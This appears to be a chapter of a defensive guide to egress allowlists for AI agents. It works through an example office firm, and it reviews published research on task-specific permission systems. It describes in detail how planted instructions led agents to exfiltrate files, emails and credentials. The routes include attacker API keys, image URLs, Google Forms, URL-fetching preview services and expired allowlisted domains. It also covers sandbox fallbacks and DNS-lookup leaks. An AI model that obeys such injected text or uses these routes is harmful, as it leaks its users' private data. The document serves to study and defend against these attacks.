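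AgentCore Code Interpreter, an AWS product that runs code for AI agents, had a fault in name lookup. Its Sandbox mode restricted ordinary connections but still allowed lookups of public domain names. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reported in March 2026 that researchers had used these lookups to extract whole files while the service still reported network access as disabled. AWS said it had intended this behaviour and rewrote its documentation. BeyondTrust (2026), the security company that found the problem, added on 22 April that AWS had since closed the route. AWS's *Resource management* now describes the mode as having "limited external network access to AWS services".

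Some products also run commands without the sandbox when it can't start. If a required program is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and continues unsandboxed. GitLab Duo does the same, and its job can then reach any host that the underlying machine can reach. The makers chose this so that work could continue, but if the agent runs overnight, nobody may read the warning in time. Both products have a setting that stops the work instead, and a firm that relies on the host list should turn it on.

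Even with that setting, a GitLab project that supplies its own software image also supplies the program that GitLab checks for, so it could pass the check with a substitute that isolates nothing. GitLab advises restricting outbound traffic on the machine or network where jobs run, which works whether or not the sandbox starts.

When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude Code can also ask to run it again outside the sandbox. The request goes through the normal permission rules. Unless an administrator disables this option, enforcement of the host list depends partly on users reading the permission prompts.

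The office firm can catch many of these faults by running its exfiltration test automatically at the start of each session. If a name lookup or a request to an unlisted host gets out, the software does not start the agent. The firm should repeat the test from each connector, because connectors may bypass the proxy.

### Entries that outlive their owners

A list can also become unsafe even when nobody has changed it and the proxy works perfectly. In September 2025, Noma Security, a security company, disclosed ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's AI agent platform, Agentforce. An attacker could submit instructions through a web form meant for prospective customers. When an employee later asked the agent about that submission, the agent read the instructions, collected customer data and placed it in an image URL. Loading the image sent the data to the host in that URL.

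Salesforce's pages could load images only from a list of approved hosts. But one domain on the list had expired, and Noma's researchers bought it for about five dollars. The data then went to that domain, which was still on the list. Salesforce recovered the domain and tightened its checks on the addresses its agents can use.

In terms of the set argument, buying the domain added an allowed destination to R, the set of destinations an attacker can read, without changing A, the allowlist. Inspecting the list would therefore not have revealed this change.

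In 2026, OX Security, which sells tools for securing software, found that 2.3% of the MCP server host names it counted no longer resolved, meaning that a lookup returned no address. This single vendor's figure doesn't show how many of those names an attacker could take over, because a lookup can also fail during a temporary fault or after the owner of a live domain deletes one subdomain. The count also leaves out the most dangerous cases, domains that an attacker has already bought, because those resolve normally.

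If each of the office firm's 12 hosts had an independent 2.3% chance of being dead, the chance that at least one was dead would be 1 − 0.977¹², or about 24%. Established suppliers probably maintain their domains better than the makers of small MCP servers do, so the firm's true risk should be lower. A ready-made list of 70 or 170 hosts has more entries that could be neglected. OpenAI promises to keep its Codex list up to date, but in 2026 the list still included rubyforge.org, the domain of a code-hosting site that had closed in 2014.

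The firm can find abandoned entries with a weekly script that looks up every listed host and flags any that fail. The script can also compare each domain's registration date with the date the firm added the entry. If the registration is newer, the domain has lapsed and someone, possibly an attacker, has registered it again. The script should suspend that entry until an employee has confirmed the new owner.

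Subdomains need a separate check, because a supplier may point one at a rented cloud service and later cancel the service. On some clouds, another customer can then claim the abandoned name and receive whatever agents send there, even though the supplier's main domain is still properly registered. The employee responsible for the entry should ask the supplier each year whether it still uses that exact host, and remove the entry when the contract ends.

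## How can data leak through an allowed destination?

An allowlist entry can be dangerous even if the host's owner never changes and the proxy works perfectly. The entry permits everything an agent can do there, which may include storing data where someone else can read it.

Suppose the office firm's customer database, crm.example, is a service that thousands of other firms use through the same host name. An attacker opens a trial account there and gets an API key. In the next version of the contract email, the attacker asks the assistant to upload the contract to crm.example with that key. The proxy lets the request through because crm.example is on the allowlist, and the contract arrives in the attacker's account.

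By opening the account, the attacker added crm.example to R, the set of destinations they can read, so the allowlist's guarantee no longer held.

### The Claude Cowork uploads

Researchers demonstrated this kind of attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer cut off from most of the user's system, and an egress proxy limits which hosts that code can reach. The proxy's allowlist had to include api.anthropic.com because Cowork needs Anthropic's API to work.

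According to Anthropic, the attack started with a malicious file in the folder the user had shared with Cowork. The file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and sent them to the Files API, the part of Anthropic's API that stores uploads. The API stores each upload in the account whose key comes with it, so the files went to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the uploads because it checked only the host name, which was on the allowlist.

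The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in October 2025, before Cowork existed. His article *Claude Pirate*, on Embrace The Red, describes it in the code-running feature of Anthropic's chat product. Despite its name, the default network setting, "Package managers only", also allowed api.anthropic.com, which was the first entry on Anthropic's published list for that setting. In Rehberger's demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarise a document with instructions planted in it. Claude followed them, saving the user's latest conversation to a file and uploading it to Rehberger's account. Claude often refused the planted instructions, so he had to rework them before the attack succeeded reliably.

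Anthropic closed his report after an hour, saying it concerned model safety and was outside the scope of its programme for security flaws. Five days later, it confirmed that such flaws were in scope and that it should not have closed the report.

The weakness was still there when Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor published a demonstration, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. The user gave Cowork a folder of property documents and a Word file that looked like a guide to analysing them but contained injected text too small and pale to see. Claude uploaded a loan estimate that included parts of social security numbers, and Cowork never asked the user for approval. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but the stronger Opus 4.5 also uploaded customer records in a separate test.

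Anthropic fixed the problem by using the account check described in the previous section, which accepts only the session's own token and so rejects an attacker's key. The proxy that runs this check also blocks headers that could cause Anthropic's servers to fetch data from elsewhere. Rehberger had proposed a similar rule for the chat product, letting its sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

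The case led Anthropic to view an allowlist entry as a "capability grant". It had listed api.anthropic.com because Cowork needed to call a model, but the entry also let Cowork upload files to any Anthropic account.

### Many customers under one domain

A service is multi-tenant if many unrelated customers use it under one domain. They may all share one host name, as on Anthropic's API, or each may have a subdomain, as often happens on cloud hosting services.

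Data can leak through a wildcard entry if an attacker controls a subdomain that matches it. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) warns about wildcard entries for Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, where any customer, including an attacker, can create a server or storage space with a matching name. An administrator should list only the exact host that the firm rents.

An exact allowlist entry doesn't prevent a leak if the listed service is designed to show its users what other people send. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a default allowlist, meant to limit which sites the browser in Google's coding tool could open, that included webhook.site, a service that logs the requests it receives. In PromptArmor's demonstration, instructions hidden in an online guide led the agent to put cloud credentials and private code into a webhook.site URL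 and open it. The attacker could then read the credentials and code in the service's log.

### Public posts and forms

If an agent can publish data at an allowed destination, an attacker can get it without having a private account there. Administrators often allow GitHub and npm, the public library of JavaScript packages, so that coding agents can download software. But PromptArmor points out that anyone can also publish on them. Injected instructions could lead an agent to put private files into a public repository or package, where the attacker can download them.

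The agent might publish the files with the attacker's key, or with the user's own key if that key is in the sandbox. A check like Anthropic's would allow a request made with the user's key, because the key belongs to the user's account.

Web forms can accept data without requiring the sender to have an account. Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, let the user's browser load images only from listed hosts, including docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* shows how an attacker could exploit this by sending the user one email. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, instructions in that email led the assistant to include an image in its answer. The image's address was a Google Forms link filled in with the text of other emails, and the browser submitted the form when it tried to load the image.

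PromptArmor extracted parts of more than 40 emails with a single answer, and the user didn't have to open the malicious email. Willison (2026) points out that Google Forms saves data sent in a GET request, so a rule that allows only read methods such as GET would not have stopped this leak.

### Services that pass data on

Some services fetch any web address they receive, for instance to show a preview of the page. An attacker who can't see what such a service receives can still get the stolen data by having the service request an address that contains the data and points to the attacker's server.

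Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to a user's mail and files. The security company Aim Security had developed the attack in January 2025. The attacker emailed an employee instructions worded as an ordinary business request, so Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection missed them. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and put private data from those documents into an image address in its answer. Microsoft's filter removed ordinary links to outside sites but missed links written in a less common way.

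The user's program would have loaded that image automatically, but an allowlist blocked requests to the attacker's server. Aim Security got around it by sending the image request to a Microsoft Teams preview service. That service was on the list, and it requested the attacker's address, which contained the data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public announcement, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

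A similar leak appeared a year later through Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that began when a user clicked a link to Copilot's search page. Instructions in the link made Copilot find an email and put its title, which might include a login code, into an image address. The browser requested the image from Bing, which was on the allowlist, and Bing fetched it from the attacker's server. Microsoft's filter turned such images into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished its answer, when the browser had already sent the request. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too and says there is no evidence of malicious use, according to The Next Web.

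Varonis advises administrators to treat any allowed domain that fetches URLs supplied by users as a possible route for data to leak. In the set argument, R must therefore include services that forward data to the attacker, even if the attacker can't read anything on those services directly.

A permitted service can also have a security flaw that opens a way out, as OpenAI (2026) found in July 2026 with the package server mentioned in the previous section.

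### When the only recipient is the user

In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described how data could leak through the user's own address, seemingly the safest entry on a list of email recipients. Copilot Cowork is Microsoft's office agent and a separate product from Claude Cowork. It normally asked for approval before sending an email or a Teams message, but not when the recipient was the user. The messages it sent without approval could contain images stored on outside servers.

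The user in the demonstration had installed a file of working instructions in which five of the 81 lines were malicious. The agent followed them and collected download links for the user's files, which anyone could use without logging in. It put the links into image addresses and sent the user a Teams message containing the images. When the user opened the message, Teams tried to load the images and so sent the links to the attacker's server. Willison (2026), commenting on the case, called preventing exfiltration the biggest challenge in designing systems of agents.

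The attack worked in all five trials, including when the user worded the request differently. Five trials are too few to estimate a success rate, and all of them used the same malicious file. But the case shows that a short recipient list may not be enough, since even an agent that can email only its owner could leak data this way. The agent's egress proxy would not detect the leak because the user's own computer requests the image.

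PromptArmor suggests that administrators block downloads of sensitive files from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. But users could then open those files only in a browser, not in Word or Excel, and could not print them.

The office firm has a simpler option because it controls the wrapper around its assistant's email tool. The wrapper can remove outside images from every message before sending it. It should also remove unfamiliar links, since the user might click one and some messaging programs fetch link previews automatically.

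### How common are unsafe entries?

Researchers found these leaks by looking for them, so the cases don't show how many allowlists have the same weakness. Better evidence comes from websites, which can send each visitor's browser a content security policy listing the hosts from which the browser may load scripts, images and other content. The image allowlists in Superhuman and Microsoft 365 Copilot were policies of this type.

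These policies are mainly meant to stop attackers from running their own scripts on someone else's site. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) tested how well they do this, using 26,011 different policies found in a Google index of about 106 billion web addresses. They looked for two kinds of host that an attacker could use to run a script despite the policy. The first kind lets whoever requests a script choose part of its text, and the second has a copy of AngularJS, a programming library that can run commands written into a page. They found 194,908 domains of the first kind and 101,330 of the second, and checked whether each policy listed any of them.

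Of the 15 domains that policies listed most often for scripts, 14 were unsafe, although two of these were unsafe only in combination with another setting. Of all the policies, 75.81% listed at least one unsafe domain.

Among the policies meant to stop malicious scripts, 87.63% would have failed whatever hosts they listed, because they had a setting that lets a browser run scripts written directly into the page. Even among the 2,437 strict policies, which had no such setting and no entry that matched every host, 41.65% listed an unsafe domain. The true share is probably higher, because the automatic search covered only a few of the possible problems.

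Longer lists were much less safe than very short ones. The median policy listed 12 hosts, the same number as the office firm's allowlist. The researchers could bypass 94.8% of policies of that length, though this figure may include policies with other mistakes.

Fixing the ten domains responsible for the most failures would have made little difference. Those domains alone were enough to defeat 68% of all policies, but even if they had removed every unsafe function the researchers found, an attacker could still have defeated 66% through other listed hosts.

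These percentages can't be applied directly to agents, because the study covered harmful code coming in rather than private data going out, and it describes the web of 2016. But site owners made the same mistake as Anthropic when they allowed a host for one function without knowing what else it could do. The host's operator often has no reason to remove the unsafe function, because it does no harm until another site relies on an allowlist. Roth, Barron and colleagues later studied the policies of 10,000 highly ranked domains and found that expired or misspelled entries could also defeat lists that looked secure.

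### Narrowing an entry

A firm can limit what an agent may do at a permitted host, but each limit leaves some ways to leak data.

| Limit | What it stops | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hosts instead of wildcards | Data sent to a stranger's subdomain | Data sent to a stranger's account on the same host |
| Reading methods only | Ordinary uploads and posts | Data written into a URL |
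| One permitted account | Uploads with an attacker's key | Data published or shared from the firm's own account |
| No free text | Whole documents | Short secrets hidden in permitted values |
| Content inspection | Data in a form the filter recognises | Encoded or reworded data |

Allowing only HTTP methods that read data, such as GET, is a good limit for GitHub and npm if the agent only downloads software. The agent could still write a secret into a URL, but an attacker normally can't see the requests that GitHub receives. The same limit fails on Google Forms because a form can save data from a URL, and the form's owner can read it. So before relying on this limit, a firm needs to know whether the service stores or displays the contents of URLs.

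The firm can also restrict an entry to one path on a host, but this is less reliable in browser policies. Weichselbaum and colleagues explain that if any host on the list redirects the browser to another listed host, the browser stops enforcing the path. A proxy that decrypts each request can check the full URL again after every redirect.

Binding an allowlist entry to one account stops the attack on Claude Cowork, but the attacker may instead ask the agent to share something from that account. For example, the agent could upload the contract to the firm's own storage and create a public link to it. The firm should give the agent an API key that can't publish files, create public links or invite other users.

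For its customer database, the office firm can use the narrow tool described in the previous section. The tool accepts only a customer number and a phone number, so an injected email can't make the assistant add a contract or another API key. But an attacker who is a customer and can see their own record online could ask the assistant to hide a secret in that record's phone number.

If the tool accepts any ten digits, one phone number can hold about 33 bits of information (10 × log₂10). A random 12-character password contains about 79 bits, so three updates could leak it. A contract of 50,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take about 12,000 updates. The firm could stop the contract from leaking this way with a cap of, say, 20 updates a day, but that cap would not protect the password, so the assistant should not have access to passwords.

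Content inspection examines the data itself. A filter could block any request that contains card numbers or passages from documents marked confidential. This works fairly well against mistakes, because an agent has no reason to disguise data it sends accidentally. But an attacker can ask the agent to disguise the data. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, for example, the prompt included an instruction for Claude to encode the credentials before sending them. Both of Microsoft's output filters also failed, one because it didn't recognise a link and the other because it ran too late.

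Before a firm adds a host, PromptArmor recommends asking whether strangers can get their own addresses there, whether its API would accept an attacker's key, and whether the agent could submit data to a place the attacker controls. Given Varonis' warning, the firm should also ask whether the host fetches addresses that users supply. The firm can test the answers by opening a second account on the service, as a stranger would, and trying to send a dummy file to that account from the assistant's sandbox. If the file arrives, the firm should narrow the entry or leave the host off the list.

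### Do these leaks make allowlists pointless?

Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that nobody could maintain a secure list of script hosts for a complex web application. They proposed replacing the list with a nonce, a single-use random token that the website attaches to each script it approves. The browser runs only scripts with the right token, so an attacker would have to guess the token to run their own script.

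Anthropic's session token works in a similar way, because it shows that a request comes from the right account. A nonce works because the browser checks every script before running it. But an attacker's server will accept stolen data without any token, so an agent still needs a list of allowed hosts to stop it from contacting that server. Anthropic kept its allowlist and added the token check for its own API.

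Switching to a blocklist would make these leaks easier. The firm can't block a service its agent needs, so a blocklist would have to permit api.anthropic.com for Cowork, as the allowlist does. It would also permit every unlisted host. In the notation used earlier, if the blocklist B contains none of the hosts in the allowlist A, then every destination in A ∩ R is also outside B, so any leak that gets past the allowlist would get past the blocklist too.

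Superhuman had an allowlist for images but not for its assistant's web search. To leak data through an image, PromptArmor had to use Google Forms, which the list allowed. The web search could open any address, so PromptArmor could use it to send the user's emails straight to an attacker's server.

The allowlist was only a small obstacle in that case, since anyone can make a Google form for free in a few minutes. Attackers can also read the default lists that companies publish, as Rehberger did with Anthropic's. One careless entry can remove most of a list's protection against someone who has studied it. The list still stops an agent from sending data to a made-up address, and it stops attackers who haven't found the weak entry.

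An allowlist also makes leaks easier to repair, because data can leave only through services whose owners can fix the flaw. Microsoft closed the routes through Teams and Bing for all its customers, and Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features three days after PromptArmor's report. If an agent can send data to any server, fixing one service won't stop the leak, because the attacker can set up another server.

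## Can the allowlist be set for each task?

The office firm's allowlist includes every customer and supplier because the assistant may have to write to any of them, but a single task needs only a few. When a user asks for a summary of the new mail, the assistant doesn't have to send anything. The list would still let it email a contract to a supplier whose mailbox an attacker has broken into. The firm can prevent this with a task-specific allowlist, which software derives from one user request and discards when the task ends.

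This applies least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, describe it as giving a program only the rights its task requires and withdrawing any extra rights immediately afterwards. They argue that fixed, hand-written rules soon become inadequate for agents, whose plans change as they learn new facts.

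### From a request to a list

Suppose the user writes, "Send Lena Ortiz the signed contract." Before the assistant opens any email, software reads the request, finds Lena's address in the firm's contact book and creates an allowlist containing only that address. The assistant then searches the mailbox for the contract. If it comes across the attacker's message and tries to send a copy to the "archive", the email tool blocks the email.

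The same method works for API endpoints. The allowlist for changing a customer's phone number includes one function of the customer database, while the allowlist for writing a summary includes none.

Users phrase requests in too many ways for fixed code to interpret, so a language model usually writes the list. The model should see only the request and the tool descriptions. If it had already read the contract email, it might add the attacker's address.

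Let T be the task's list, A the firm's standing list, and R the set of destinations the attacker can read. The firm should permit only destinations on both lists, so data can leak to the attacker only through a destination in T ∩ A ∩ R. Every destination in that set is already in A ∩ R, so adding a task list never gives the attacker a new route. For the summary, T is empty, so the assistant can't send the contract anywhere.

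The firm still needs the standing list, because the request may be harmful. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the prompt the employee pasted contained the attacker's endpoint, so a list derived from that prompt would have allowed the endpoint. If an honest user names someone who isn't on the standing list, the firm can ask for approval as it would for any new recipient.

An attacker who controls a supplier's mailbox can also leave instructions in an email, wait until a user asks the assistant to write to that supplier, and receive the data then.

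### When the recipient is in a document

Suppose the user writes, "Send the signed contract to the new contact named in the handover note." The request contains no address, so software can't complete the allowlist before the assistant reads the note.

The firm could fall back on checking the address itself against the standing list, or it could check where the assistant got the address. For this task, an origin rule would accept an address only if it appears in the handover note.

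| Address the assistant tries to use | Value check against the standing list | Origin check against the note |
|---|---|---|
| The new contact's, from the note | Refused if the firm hasn't listed it yet | Permitted |
| The "archive", from the contract email | Refused | Refused |
| A listed supplier with a hacked mailbox, from the contract email | Permitted | Refused |
| The attacker's, which the attacker has added to the note | Refused | Permitted |

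The last row shows that the strength of an origin check depends on the firm's control over the source. The check is strong if only employees can edit the note. But if the user had asked the assistant to use the address in the supplier's latest email, an attacker could have supplied the address by forging that email.

A tool call doesn't show where its arguments came from. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to reorder a shirt for a user. While looking in the user's email for a verification code for the checkout, the agent reads an advertisement telling it to buy a different product. Its call to the purchase tool contains a valid product number whether it reorders the shirt or buys the advertised product, so the software needs a record of whether that number came from the user's order history or from the advertisement.

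One way to get such a record is to ask the agent. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) has the agent report the source of every argument and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The system treats the user's contacts as a trusted source and received email as an untrusted one. In ambiguous cases, it uses an allowlist that passes an argument only if the value is already known and came from a trusted source. A language model judges the remaining cases.

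Sequeira and colleagues tested the whole system on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two benchmarks that give an agent ordinary tasks and plant attacks in what its tools return. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack messages, travel and office work, and AgentDyn extends it with harder tasks. The system blocked 94.3% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs. But a misled agent can misreport where a value came from, so Sequeira and colleagues don't fully trust the agent's reports on their own.

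### Keeping untrusted text away from the decision

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, has a model turn the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything else. For the handover task, the program might open the note, extract an address and send the contract to it. Text in the contract email then can't add a step to the program. Someone who edited the note could still supply a false address, so CaMeL also checks what the program may do with each piece of data.

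CaMeL works poorly when the agent has to read something to find out what to do. If the user says, "Do everything on the to-do list Alice emailed me," the program can't include steps that only the email contains. Sequeira and colleagues cite AgentDyn's finding that CaMeL completed 0% of open-ended tasks.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that labels data instead. One label records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and another records who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both pieces were, and only people who may read both may read it. If Ana, Ben and Cy may read one file, and Ben, Cy and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cy may read a summary of the two.

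Before the agent sends a message, FIDES can apply two rules:

- The decision to send and the choice of recipient must depend only on trusted data, although the message body may contain untrusted text.
- Every recipient must be entitled to read the message.

The second rule covers a case that destination lists miss. In the test by Baek and colleagues, an assistant had to avoid sharing a note about a possible lawsuit with two partners who were legitimate recipients of another message. If the source of the note carried a label naming the three employees entitled to read it, FIDES would block an email containing the note if it were addressed to both the three employees and the two partners.

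In a simple version of this design, an agent that had read one untrusted email could no longer choose a recipient. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the main model only the variable's name, so the main model never reads an attacker's instructions. To email a colleague a summary of the new mail, the main model passes the variable to a separate model that has no tools, gets back another variable containing the summary, and calls the email tool to send it.

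The separate model can also choose from a fixed set of options, and the firm can decide that such a choice is safe enough to act on. If the user wants a reply sent to whichever of five known contacts an email mentions, the separate model can pick one of the five. An attacker could influence that choice but couldn't add a sixth address.

FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies. Without the policy checks, practical attacks succeeded against every design Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so hiding text from the main model was not enough to prevent them. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model.

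The firm has to label its data sources before any of this works. FIDES also doesn't prevent every indirect leak. If private data determines which tool the agent calls, an attacker who can see the calls may learn something about the data.

### Rules that change during the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the list grow and shrink as the agent works. Its rules name the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may use, and the software blocks any call that no rule permits. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes changes after the agent reads something.

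In their example, the user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The initial rules allow only a search for that email.
2. The to-do list asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's own Slack account. The model proposes allowing three more tools, to read mail, look up the Slack account and send Slack messages. This permits calls that the old rules refused, so it needs approval.
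3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice". The model narrows the rule so that Slack messages can go only to that name, which takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. If the model falls for this and proposes allowing the email tool, the change again needs approval. If nobody approves it, Progent blocks the send.

Progent uses a solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, to compare each proposed set of permitted calls with the current one. If the current set already includes every call in the new one, Progent applies the change. Otherwise it asks a person or follows a predetermined rule. An attacker's text may mislead the model that proposes changes, but it can't silently add a permission.

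However, the solver doesn't check where a value came from. After step 2, the agent is allowed to send Slack messages to anyone until it has looked up the user's name. If an attacker could alter the result of that lookup, the model might narrow the rule to the attacker's account, and the solver would accept the change because the new rule allows fewer recipients. The firm would therefore still need to know who can edit the handover note.

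On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieved their goal, from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent kept completing its ordinary tasks. The result differed with the way Progent handled changes:

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial rules only, with no changes | 2.5% |
| Every proposed change approved automatically | 1.0% |
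| A person reviews the initial rules and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the benefit came from the initial rules alone, which are the closest in this test to a list fixed before the agent reads anything. Automatic approval did slightly better, probably because most changes removed permissions the task no longer needed. Only 6% of changes expanded permissions.

The 0% figure is weaker evidence about real offices, because Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject any change that added a malicious address. Claude Code's users, who approved nearly every permission prompt, may not be so careful. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's results may cause Progent's updates to relax the rules. The solver now flags such a change to a person, who still has to refuse it.

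Shi and colleagues also tried attacks designed to get around Progent, including text asking the model to permit whatever tools the attack needed. These raised the attack success rate only marginally, even when every change to the rules was approved automatically. In the main tests, GPT-4o, an older model, ran the agents and wrote the rules. The attack success rate stayed below 5% when other models wrote the rules.

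### What the agent learns from a refusal

Blocking an agent's call can protect the data but still make the task fail if the agent doesn't know what to do next. Summers and colleagues tested how much it matters to explain the refusal. Their software stores the user's request, each tool call and each result in database tables. When the agent proposes a call, the software checks the call and the records it came from against rules for that task. If the call breaks a rule, the software blocks it and tells the agent which sources it may use instead.

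Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rules from each user's request and a description of the tools. For one group of tests, its instructions said to treat destinations as follows:

- If the request names a recipient, the agent may send only to that recipient.
- If the request points to a document or message that contains the recipient, the address must appear there, and a model must check that text for prompt injection.
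- If the request needs no recipient, the email tool refuses every send.
- If the request names a website, the agent may visit only that site. If it names none, web visits get no rule.

In the handover task, the agent might first try the archive address from the contract email. A useful refusal would include the rule that the contract may go only to the contact in the handover note. The agent could then look up the right address and finish the job.

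The main comparison ran Qwen3 235B, an open model from Alibaba, on AgentDyn's shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks. With the rules and specific explanations, the agent completed 61% of its tasks and none of the attacks succeeded. Nine other defences did worse on at least one measure. With six of them, including CaMeL and Progent, few attacks succeeded but the agent also completed few tasks. With the other three, the agent completed many tasks but many attacks succeeded.

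Summers and colleagues then kept the rules the same and changed only the response to a violation. Attack success stayed close to zero with every response, but the share of tasks completed as the user asked (the task success rate) varied widely. The last column below is calculated from the 61% result.

| Response when a call breaks a rule | Change in task success from no defence | Approximate task success |
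|---|---|---|
| End the task | −36.2 points | 18% |
| Say only that the agent has violated a security policy | −10.5 points | 44% |
| Explain which rule it broke and what it may do instead | +6.5 points | 61% |

Ending the task at the first violation lost about two thirds of the tasks the undefended agent would have completed. A specific explanation did better than no defence, because it brought the agent back to the user's task after an attack diverted it.

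The paper prints these changes with percent signs, but they are almost certainly percentage points. It reports that attack success on AgentDyn fell by 40.9% on average, with starting rates of 30% to 74% and final rates of 0.2% to 14% across its four benchmarks. A relative fall of 40.9% from even the lowest starting rate would have left nearly 18%, which is above the highest final rate. The paper also gives +6.5 both for Qwen3 alone and for the average of five models, so one of those figures may be wrong.

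On AgentDojo's office tasks, the rules raised average task success by 12.7 points and cut attack success by 23.7 points. The exception was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which was already close to perfect without a defence. The rules reduced its attack success rate to zero, but they were so strict that they also blocked some safe actions and lowered its task success.

A refusal can also include a way for the agent to get permission. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove that under their rules an agent can't resolve a recipient problem by reading more, so it needs something else, such as approval for that exact call or a trusted program that removes the confidential parts. The approval doesn't widen the list for later calls.

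Their system also checks recipients before a tool reads the data. If one tool both opens a confidential file and emails it, a check based only on what the agent has already read would allow the call, because the agent hasn't yet read anything confidential. The system completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks on two test sets, and Kravchenko and colleagues observed no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs.

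### Attacks outside the benchmarks

The 0% result for Environment Steering depends on the attacks that Summers and colleagues used, which on AgentDyn were one standard kind of injected text that did not adapt to the rules. The instructions for writing those rules leave out Cc and Bcc because the checking software couldn't handle those fields. If the user asked the assistant to email Lena, an attacker who had read the instructions could request a blind copy, and the recipient rule would pass the message. The office firm's wrapper would still have to check every recipient field.

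Web visits are another gap. If the user asks for a cheaper paper supplier without naming a site, the rules should, under the instructions, let the agent open any page, and an attacker could get the agent to put private data into a URL. But the model that wrote the rules didn't always follow these instructions. For the request "Please buy a smart watch for me", it blocked all web visits. That was harmless for a purchase inside the shop's own catalogue, but the same rule would make research impossible.

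Destination rules were also only part of the defence. Some AgentDyn attacks put the injected instructions in the same document as information the task needs, so no origin rule could separate the two. For those attacks, the system used a language model to look for instructions aimed at the agent, so the result depended partly on how well that model detected them.

The tests also used only open models. Summers and colleagues left out the leading closed models because attacks like those in AgentDojo and AgentDyn consistently failed against them even without a defence. Opus 4.8 identified one as "a classic prompt-injection attack". These benchmarks therefore can't show whether a task list would make such a model safer. A stronger attack might succeed, and then the list would matter, but that would need testing.

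The Environment Steering and Progent experiments don't measure the effect of destination lists on their own or compare them with blocklists. Progent's 2.5% result comes closest, but its initial rules also limited which tools the agent could call. Shi and colleagues also compared Progent with a filter that removes whole tools without looking at their arguments. With the filter, more attacks succeeded and the agent completed fewer tasks. This suggests that limits on arguments such as recipients are useful, although the two systems differ in other ways.

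A direct test would run the same agent on the same tasks under four conditions: no list, a blocklist, a standing allowlist and a task-specific allowlist. The attacker should be able to read each list before choosing a destination for the data, since a real attacker may be able to.

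## Where does a blocklist still help?

A firm can use an allowlist and a blocklist together. The software then permits a destination only if it is on the allowlist A and not on the blocklist B, which leaves the set A \ B. Blaxel's *Proxy domains*, part of the manual for a service that runs agents' code in sandboxes, breaks the rule into three steps:

1. If the destination matches a blocklist entry, refuse it.
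2. Otherwise, if the allowlist has entries and none of them matches, refuse it.
3. Otherwise, permit it.

With Blaxel, an empty allowlist permits everything that isn't forbidden, so someone who deletes the last entry is left with a plain blocklist.

If the blocklist and allowlist have no destination in common, the blocklist refuses only requests that the allowlist would refuse anyway. For example, the office firm's allowlist contains 12 exact hosts, none of which is a phishing domain, so adding 10,000 phishing domains to its blocklist would not stop any more requests. The blocklist becomes useful when an allowlist entry covers destinations the firm doesn't want to allow.

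### Exceptions to a broad entry

Suppose the firm's accounting supplier runs its service on dozens of subdomains of ledger.example and often changes them, so the firm allows *.ledger.example. One subdomain, share.ledger.example, lets any customer publish files for strangers to download, so the firm puts it on the blocklist.

| Request to | On the allowlist | On the blocklist | If deny wins | If allow wins |
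|---|---|---|---|---|
| api.ledger.example | Yes | No | Permitted | Permitted |
| share.ledger.example | Yes | Yes | Refused | Permitted |
| drop.attacker.example | No | No | Refused | Refused |
| forms.ledger.example, a public form service the supplier has just launched | Yes | No | Permitted | Permitted |

Only the request to share.ledger.example depends on which list takes precedence. If the allowlist took precedence, the software would permit exactly the destinations in A, and the blocklist, B, would have no effect.

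The request to forms.ledger.example gets through because nobody at the firm knew about the new service. Among the addresses a wildcard allows, the firm must again list bad destinations one by one. That may be acceptable for a supplier with a handful of known services, but not for Amazon's file storage, which GitLab's recommended list covers with a wildcard. An attacker can open storage there under a new name at any time.

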